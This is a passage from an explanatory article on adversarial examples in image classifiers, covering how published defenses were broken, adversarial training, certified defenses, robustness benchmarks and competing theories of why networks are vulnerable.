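Buckman's team already had a result that should have made them doubt their white-box attack. That attack left the network with about 80 percent accuracy, while a black-box attack, which used examples built against another model, reduced accuracy to 67 percent. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so this gap meant the white-box attack was flawed.

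### Better tests, same result

These studies also produced advice on how to test a defense. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to use the strongest known attacks, assume the attacker knows about the defense, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. Athalye and colleagues asked designers to make precise claims that others could check and to finish with an adaptive attack, one created after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of it.

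They listed five warning signs of hidden gradients as well. One is the thermometer result, in which black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A tester should also be suspicious if:

- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger cap does not make the attack more successful;
- the attack sometimes fails even with no cap at all.

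In 2019 many of the same researchers expanded this advice into a long set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

Designers followed much of the advice, and their defenses still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses from the three leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them.

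| Study | Defenses examined | Circumvented | Designers had tried an adaptive attack | Code available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none | 3 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly | About a third | 4 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all | 13 |

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. But the team did not drop any defense from the study after seeing the results, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the attacks worked. Most of the defenses were no more robust than the ordinary models they were meant to improve on.

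One defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, in order to make the gradient useless to attackers. Its designers assumed that an attacker without a gradient could do little, and they reported 50 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defense with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around each picture, which smoothed out the jumps the defense had created, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent.

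The original evaluation of another defense used a custom version of a standard attack, without the step that keeps only the gradient's sign. The attack was meant to fool the classifier and the defense's two checks at once by minimizing a sum of four terms, which was very hard to do. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack, creating an example that the network misclassified with high confidence and then moving it back towards the original picture until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the defense detected none of the attacks.

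In a third case, a seemingly careful evaluation used too weak an attack. The defense had a separate detector for each label, and the designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors for wrong labels. An attacker only needs to fool the detector for the label the classifier chooses, so the attack wasted most of the permitted perturbation. An attack with a better objective cut robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent.

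None of this required new techniques. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack on an earlier defense without asking how their own defense differed. Tramèr and colleagues therefore warned readers not to copy their attacks as templates. They offered an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They didn't think automation would solve the problem either. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks from 2020, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses, and in two cases it only partly broke a defense that a hand-designed attack broke completely.

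Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list of five warning signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, reported that researchers now commonly treated a defense that showed none of the signs as free of hidden gradients. They found that the list could not establish whether defenses that add random noise hide their gradients.

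### One minus sign

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre, which filters a picture before a classifier sees it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that some of the published results were impossible. For example, the Sabre paper reported about 93 percent accuracy under a max-norm cap of 0.5. A cap that large lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Sabre's designers replied that the theory was sound but did not guarantee that an attack would find such a perturbation. This reply misses the point, because an attacker can make the grey square without searching for it.

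Sabre's code explained the results. Its designers had applied BPDA, a technique for approximating a missing gradient, to a filter that already had a usable one, so a rough estimate replaced the accurate gradient. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and Sabre's accuracy fell to zero.

The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with another tiny edit. One revision added a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on the final version, accuracy rose to 100 percent. He reasoned that if following the gradient raised accuracy, going the other way might lower it. He put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, and accuracy dropped to 4 percent. He sent the designers the resulting images, but they did not agree to check them.

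In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed alignment researchers what appears to be the same attack. The model in his recorded demonstration had 92 percent accuracy on clean images. On a sample of images, it scored 100 percent under its designers' attack and 5 percent after he flipped the sign.

Following the 2019 guidelines would have exposed the problem. Carlini lists seven of their recommendations that Sabre's designers had not followed, including the one on adaptive attacks. The designers said that they had taken "adaptive" to mean picking the most effective of several standard attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and screenshots of the paper, and pointed it to the relevant passages, it identified two of the impossible results. The year before, the same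 conference had accepted another defense with a clearly flawed evaluation. These two papers show that expert reviewers at a leading conference could still miss such mistakes, though not how common the mistakes were by then.

### Why designers believed their results

The defenses failed because the problem is hard, but many capable researchers thought theirs had worked. One reason is that mistakes in testing a defense usually make it look better. A bug in an ordinary classifier tends to lower its score, which prompts its designers to look for the bug, whereas a bug in an attack raises the defense's score, so the defense's designers have less reason to look. They also have less incentive to break a defense they have spent months building and want to publish.

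Testing a defense also takes skill that was hard to learn from the literature. According to Tramèr and colleagues, earlier papers on breaking defenses usually presented only the final, successful attack, so readers could not see the failed attempts or learn how the attackers had diagnosed them. Tramèr's team therefore described how they developed each of their thirteen attacks, starting with their first reading of the defense's paper.

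Publication incentives probably contributed to the failures. Carlini argues that reviewers find claims of near-perfect robustness much more tempting than claims of small improvements. If so, conferences will tend to select the defenses with the most flawed tests, because those have the highest scores. This is the opinion of someone who has spent years breaking defenses, and none of these studies measured the effect. There is also some evidence against his argument. One of the two ICLR papers whose claims survived in 2018 was accepted with a properly tested result of only 16 percent accuracy, at a cap where ordinary adversarial training achieved over 70 percent.

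Even with perfect tests and honest incentives, the defender has a harder job than the attacker. Under a max-norm cap of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. The defender's model has to classify all of them correctly, because an attacker only needs to find one that it gets wrong.

Defenders are also at a disadvantage because publishing a defense means going first, and anyone can then study it for as long as they like. Goodfellow considers this the main reason the problem remained unsolved. He notes that if the attacker has to go first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. Adversarial training, the main approach to survive this scrutiny, partly offsets the disadvantage by generating new attacks against the model throughout training.

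## Which defenses held, and how well do they work now?

The defense that lasted was a stronger version of adversarial training. Goodfellow's team had trained networks on a one-step attack in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a multi-step attack instead. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine new defenses in 2018, this was one of the two whose claims held up, and nearly every leading defense since then has built on it. Other researchers have worked on certified defenses, which come with proofs that no future attack can overturn, but so far these proofs cover smaller perturbations or require smaller networks.

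### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, as in the first section, and the trainer looks for weights θ that keep that maximum small. Ordinary training solves the same problem with δ fixed at zero. If the loss is low at the true maximum, no permitted perturbation fools the network, including any found by attacks invented later.

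The team approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated attack from the first section:

next x′ = project( x′ + α × sign(gradient of loss(θ, x′, y) with respect to x′) )

Here x′ is the altered picture and α is the step size. "Project" means moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the cap is 8 brightness levels, the value must stay between 92 and 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient is positive each time, steps of 2 take the value to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. For CIFAR-10, the team used seven such steps on every training picture. They then adjusted the weights as usual, using the altered pictures instead of the originals.

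The method works only if PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. To check, the team ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment could not rule out a rare, far more damaging perturbation that gradients don't lead to, but the conjecture has held up well. The team's strongest attack left their CIFAR-10 network with 45.8 percent accuracy. RobustBench, which uses attacks developed years later, lists the paper's model at 44.04 percent.

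Single-step training takes much less computation than multi-step training, and it works when the cap is small, because the loss is then close to linear over the permitted range and one step lands near the maximum. With a larger cap, the network can overfit to the narrow set of examples the one-step attack produces, learning to resist that attack but not PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10. At a cap of 2/255, a network trained with the fast gradient sign method kept about 75 percent accuracy under strong attack. At 12/255, it classified 80 percent of clean pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones. A modified single-step method avoided this collapse, keeping 32 percent accuracy under attack at the same cap.

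The original results were very good on MNIST and mediocre on CIFAR-10. With a max-norm cap of 0.3 on the perturbation, the MNIST network classified 98.8 percent of clean digits correctly and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. With a cap of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of clean pictures correctly and 45.8 percent under attack. An undefended network scores zero under attacks of this kind.

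Robustness also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images. The researchers wrote that their results suggested secure neural networks were "within reach", and they invited others to attack their published models.

### Defenses with a proof

PGD finds a bad perturbation, but a worse one may exist. A certified defense calculates a bound that is at least as bad as the true worst case. If the correct label still scores highest under that bound, no permitted perturbation can change the model's answer.

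Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a method of this kind in 2018, as did Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues. A network's exact worst case is very hard to find because the network bends at every rectified linear unit. Suppose the perturbation could put a unit's input anywhere between −1 and 2. The true outputs lie on a bent line, which is flat up to zero and then rises to 2. Wong and Kolter relaxed the problem by replacing the line with the triangle that encloses it. The triangle includes outputs the unit could never produce, but its sides are straight, so standard optimization methods can bound the worst case quickly enough to use during training. Raghunathan's group used a different relaxation, based on semidefinite programming, for networks with one hidden layer. Both groups trained their networks to make the bound small.

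Such bounds get looser with each layer. A method may therefore fail to certify a picture that is in fact safe, and training tends to produce simple networks that are easy to bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites Wong's observation that many of the weights in his networks became exactly zero. RobustBench lists one certified CIFAR-10 model, a five-layer network with a proof for 32.24 percent of test pictures at a cap of 8/255. It gets 32.64 percent right under the best attacks, so the proof is almost exact, but it gets only 44.73 percent of clean pictures right. Networks in this line of work are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven layers, which it describes as the usual choice in recent papers.

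Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary classifier and returns the most common answer. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved that this gives some protection, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the answer:

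R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99 percent of the curve lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01:

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The guarantee holds because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, where the classifier nearly always gave the top label. Cohen and colleagues found that the top label's probability falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Even then, a perturbation of size 1.0 lowers the probability only from 99 to about 63 percent in this example. It reaches 50 percent at 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

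The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-sized ImageNet photographs. One smoothed classifier had 67 percent clean accuracy and 49 percent certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. Another, with more noise, had 57 percent clean accuracy and 37 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognize.

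Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies. This took 110 seconds per photograph and left at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds.

The guarantee is also weaker under the max norm. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about five brightness levels per value in a CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so the same radius covers only changes of less than one level per value.

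### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many earlier evaluations were flawed, so researchers needed a common test. AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

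RobustBench ranks models by this test and also accepts stronger attacks submitted by others. It excludes defenses that make random choices or run an optimization when classifying a picture, because adaptive attacks have often broken them. Huang, Chen and Lin observe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that the models that do well under these rules all use adversarial training. The rules also exclude most methods that clean a picture with an image generator before classifying it. These methods are slow, and adaptive attacks have broken several of them.

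AutoAttack scores can still overstate robustness. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, has the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 list, 75.28 percent. An attack using BPDA, the gradient approximation from the previous section, lowered that score to 73.10 percent, slightly below the score of the same network without the add-on.

The best CIFAR-10 scores, with perturbations capped at 8/255 in max norm, have risen. Wu, Song and colleagues published the 2025 score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. That score is not on the leaderboard.

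| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A much larger network |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images |
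| 2025 | 74.97% | 95.76% | A vision transformer, trained for longer |

No 2022 model beat the 2021 score. The 2025 result still appears to be the highest as of late 2026. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, which is smaller than Wu's, scored 72.03 percent.

Most of the recent progress came from more training data. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and their robustness on new pictures can fall while their training loss is still improving. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers used diffusion models, a type of image generator, to make millions more. These pictures improve robustness even though the generator is usually trained only on CIFAR-10. A network that Wu and colleagues trained only on the real pictures kept about 57 percent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack,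 while the same design trained only on synthetic pictures kept about 74 percent.

A model with 75 percent robust accuracy still misclassifies one picture in four, either with no attack or under a permitted perturbation.

### Would more scale solve it?

The 2024 record came from a study of whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic data, the main one is:

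loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other values come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same.

The formulas indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. That many operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

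To find out why accuracy would level off below 100 percent, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model had got wrong. They averaged about 64 percent correct, and did roughly 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. If people also correctly classified every picture that the model got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

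The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer matched their labels. Some had become ambiguous, while others looked like a different object, and most of the human testers made the same mistake on those as the model. Goodfellow had argued that the cap exists to preserve a picture's label. By that standard, 8/255 is slightly too large for CIFAR-10, at least when the attack targets a robust model.

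The flawed pictures account for little of the gap between the model and people. Without them, the model's score rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human estimate is rough and comes from three people who all worked on the project. The comparison also favors people, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for perturbations that would fool a human.

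Wu's result beat the record within a year, using fewer weights and a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, which were of slightly lower quality. Bartoldson's team had fitted its formulas only to WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, while Wu's team used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The forecast is therefore better read as a limit on one approach than on robustness in general. Even so, the new design improved slowly with more training. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 passes through the data raised Wu's robust accuracy by less than three percentage points.

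### The price of robustness

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the trainer has to attack every picture before the network learns from it. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much compute. The finished network runs at normal speed, which is an advantage over smoothing.

Robust models also lose clean accuracy, and papers on them seldom make this loss easy to see. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The fairest comparison is with a normally trained network of the same design. The last column gives the average drop in clean accuracy for the models where Bunzel found an exact match.

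| Test | Best robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 74.97% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 44.07% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and the best robust model classifies fewer than half of them correctly under attack. The L2 and ImageNet scores in the table come from models that use MeanSparse and are probably a little high, since adaptive attacks lowered such models' scores by two to three points on the other two tests.

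The best robust models still make more mistakes on clean pictures than ordinary models do, but the gap has narrowed. Wu's CIFAR-10 model is wrong on 4.2 percent of clean pictures, about eight times the 0.5 percent for the best ordinary model. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19 percent clean accuracy and 69.71 percent robust accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether some trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy is unavoidable.

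### Outside the bound

A robust accuracy score applies to one norm and one cap on perturbation size. Mądry's MNIST network was strong at a cap of 0.3 but lost most of its accuracy when perturbations were slightly larger.

Training under one norm gives only partial protection under another. Huang and colleagues trained a vision transformer against max-norm attacks, and its accuracy was 73.68 percent when they tested it with an L2 cap of 0.5. Wu and colleagues trained the same type of network against L2 attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 85 percent. On ImageNet, one of Huang's networks scored 56.42 percent under the max-norm cap used in training and 47.64 percent under an L2 cap of 2.0. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing toolkit, therefore recommends attacking a model under several norms and reporting the worst result.

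Many changes that a person would barely notice, such as a slight rotation or a shift in colour, exceed every usual cap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models on a broader range of changes, including masks, image corruptions and unusual artistic styles. Ten times as much training data reduced the failure rate by only 3.2 percent on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4 percent. Zimmerli also gave some networks additional adversarial training, which helped them handle changes in structure but not in colour.

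## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Separately trained networks often misclassify the same input and assign it the same wrong label, so a good test of an explanation is whether it accounts for this transfer.

The linear explanation of 2014 passes this test, because models with similar weights are weak in the same directions. It fits other evidence less well. If networks were nearly linear within the permitted range, one large step along the gradient would work about as well as many small ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that many small steps work better. Attempts to make networks less linear, such as thermometer encoding, have also failed to make them more robust.

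### Useful patterns that people do not see

The most influential rival explanation came from a group at MIT. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. People don't notice these patterns, but networks learn them because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

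In their framework, a feature f is any rule that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

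average of [ minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a faint texture has an average of 0.3 and an attacker can lower its value by 0.5. The average falls to −0.2, so the texture now points to the wrong label. If the shape of an animal's ears has an average of 0.8, the same shift lowers it to 0.3 and the feature remains useful.

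Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of pattern. Adversarial examples transfer between networks because two networks trained on similar photographs will find many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then picked a new label for each training picture and used PGD to perturb the picture until the network gave it that label. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so a picture of a dog still looked like a dog, but its label might now be "frog". They then trained a second network from scratch on these pictures and labels and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

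In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they replaced each class's label with the next one on the list, so all dogs became "frog" and all cats became "deer". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet pictures |
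|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10 percent. The 43.7 percent is the more striking result because everything a person can see in that training set is misleading. A network that learned the visible features of dogs from it would call every normal dog a frog. The new network could only have learned to recognize dogs from the perturbations in other pictures labeled "dog". If those perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from them about normal photographs.

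The group also tested the link with transfer by training five network designs on the moved-label set, which they had built using a ResNet-50, a common design. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set. The feature account predicts this pattern, though five designs are a small sample.

### Removing the fragile patterns

In the other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, so that ordinary training would produce a robust network.

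The researchers gave an adversarially trained network a training picture, say of a ship, and recorded the signals in its second-to-last layer. They then took an unrelated picture from the training set and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same signals. They added the result to a new training set with the label "ship". Any patterns that the adversarially trained network ignored came from the unrelated picture, so those patterns would not predict the label across the new set.

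| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 norm 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The group also built a dataset in the same way from an ordinary network's features. A model trained on it reached 87.68 percent clean accuracy but had almost no robustness, so the robustness in the earlier experiment came from the choice of features, not the procedure.

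But the robustified set gave much less robustness than adversarial training, and later tests were harsher. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the usual max-norm cap of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6 percent robust accuracy, while the robustified set gave only 2.0 percent. They found that the set still contained non-robust features, so it is weak evidence about the effect of removing them all.

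### The Distill discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published other researchers' comments on the MIT paper, many with new experiments, along with the group's replies.

Gabriel Goh of OpenAI suspected that the random-label set also contained robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" can make a picture slightly more cat-like in ways that people would recognize, and if the labels are random, nothing else in the picture points consistently to another class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple linear model on that set using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy on normal test pictures, so the 63.3 percent result partly reflects robust features. The same test on the moved-label set gave 6.81 percent, below chance. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this concern was one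 of their reasons for making the moved-label set.

Preetum Nakkiran, of Harvard and OpenAI, showed that some adversarial examples really are bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it looked for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others:

minimize loss(target network, wrong label) + average loss(ten other networks, right label)

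Under a max-norm cap of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time, but the same pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the moved-label experiment with the non-transferring examples, the new network learned the wrong labels and nothing useful from the perturbations, and it scored 2.5 percent on normal pictures.

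Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns in the data. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Once a network had trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. After one pass through the data, before it had memorized them, the network was robust.

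Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also thought the results supported their account of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

They also replied, less convincingly, that networks trained on the moved-label set learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible contents of the pictures. This was true when Nakkiran repeated the experiment using ordinary PGD with an L2 cap, where the network gave the correct label to 33.2 percent of normal pictures and the moved label to 27.3 percent. It was false with a max-norm cap, where the figures were 23.7 percent and 40.4 percent.

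Eric Wallace suggested another interpretation, that the new network was copying the old one. He showed that a network can learn something useful even from a weaker network's ordinary mistakes. For example, if the weaker network labels a horse on green grass a frog, the label still reflects the fact that frogs often appear on green backgrounds. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the copying also worked between networks with different designs, so the new network could not be reproducing the old one's weights. They said it had to be learning the same features, as they had originally argued.

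Critics had stronger objections to the definition of a non-robust feature. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that combining a useless, fragile feature with a useful, robust one could produce a feature that met the definition. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because, under it, every dataset has non-robust features. The MIT group agreed that it was too loose, but argued that Goh's mixed features could not explain their results. They reasoned that an attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked pictures with their new labels would fail on normal pictures.

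### How real are the features?

A pattern can predict a picture's label without containing much information about the picture itself. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from pictures alone, for example by filling in missing patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier worked on what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with normal pictures.

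On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features gave 65 percent of normal performance with labelled training. That fell to 14 percent with a diffusion model and 7 percent with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize two altered copies of the same picture. Robust features gave between 78 and 88 percent with the three methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This limits what "feature" means here, but a classifier can still rely on a shortcut that works on new photographs, and an attacker can still reverse it.

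*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these shortcuts are small pieces of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relies heavily on a few whiskers would be easy to fool, even though whiskers are a meaningful feature of cats.

### Accuracy and readable gradients

If non-robust features help with normal pictures, a network that gives them up should become less accurate. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, also at MIT, had made this argument in 2018 with a simple artificial problem. In it, one strong feature matches the label 95 percent of the time, and small perturbations cannot flip it. Many weak features each correlate only slightly with the label.

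Suppose a classifier must predict a label that is either 1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95 percent of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The 0.03 signal is three times that, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the signal, so that each weak feature averages −0.03 times the label and the classifier is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature and accept 95 percent accuracy, however much training data it has.

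Real photographs may not work this way. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. People also classify photographs accurately and are much less fragile than networks. The losses in clean accuracy described in the previous section have shrunk over time, and they therefore seem to result more from the limits of current methods and data than from an unavoidable tradeoff.

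Tsipras and colleagues also noticed that robust networks are easier for people to interpret. When researchers display the gradient of the loss with respect to a picture as an image, it looks like static for an ordinary network but tends to follow the outlines of the object for an adversarially trained one.

Ilyas and colleagues explained this with two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points. The best classifier gives each direction a weight equal to the distance between the class centres divided by the variance in that direction. A direction in which the points barely vary therefore gets a huge weight, even if the centres are close together. Robust training acts as though each variance s were larger:

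new s = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

The term 1/λ grows with the attacker's cap. If it is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes about 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.14. If the class centres are equally far apart in both directions, the ordinary classifier weights the narrow direction 100 times as heavily as the wide one, and the robust classifier only about 9 times. The robust classifier's gradient therefore points more nearly from one class centre to the other, and people can recognize a change in that direction.

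This gave interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, models whose sensitivities they could see directly. Robust training also had practical uses. In the *Distill* discussion, Reiichiro Nakano showed that it made a ResNet much better at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting.

The readable gradients of robust networks do not explain ordinary networks. They show which pixels a robust network is sensitive to, but not how it computes its answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Methods that tidy up an ordinary network's gradients may hide the patterns it uses, so interpretability researchers cannot assume that an explanation is right because it looks sensible.

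### Errors in high dimensions

According to another group of theories, adversarial examples exist because inputs have so many dimensions. In 2018 Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google published "Adversarial Spheres", in which they studied an artificial problem with two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. A network had to tell which sphere a point was on. Their network made no mistakes on millions of random points, but they could find mistakes close to almost any point by searching along the sphere.

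The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap around the north pole of a sphere with radius 1, and the cap covers 1 percent of the surface. In 500 dimensions, the heights of points on the surface roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√500. The top 1 percent of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap's edge is about 0.10 above the equator. A typical point is therefore about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. If the cap covers a millionth of the surface, the distance to an error is still only about 0.21. Gilmer's team proved that, for a given error rate, no other arrangement of the errors puts them farther away on average.

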